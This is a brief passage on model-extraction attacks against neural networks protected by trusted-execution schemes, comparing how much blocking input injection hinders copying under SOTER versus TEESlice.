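Once the owner blocks injection, the attacker has to use natural inputs, and the number of queries needed depends on what the device still exposes. Blocking injection would do little to stop someone from making a working copy of a network protected by SOTER, because the exposed weights and a few ordinary queries are usually enough. They are not enough with TEESlice, so injection would help the attacker much more there, and the checks at the boundary matter more.
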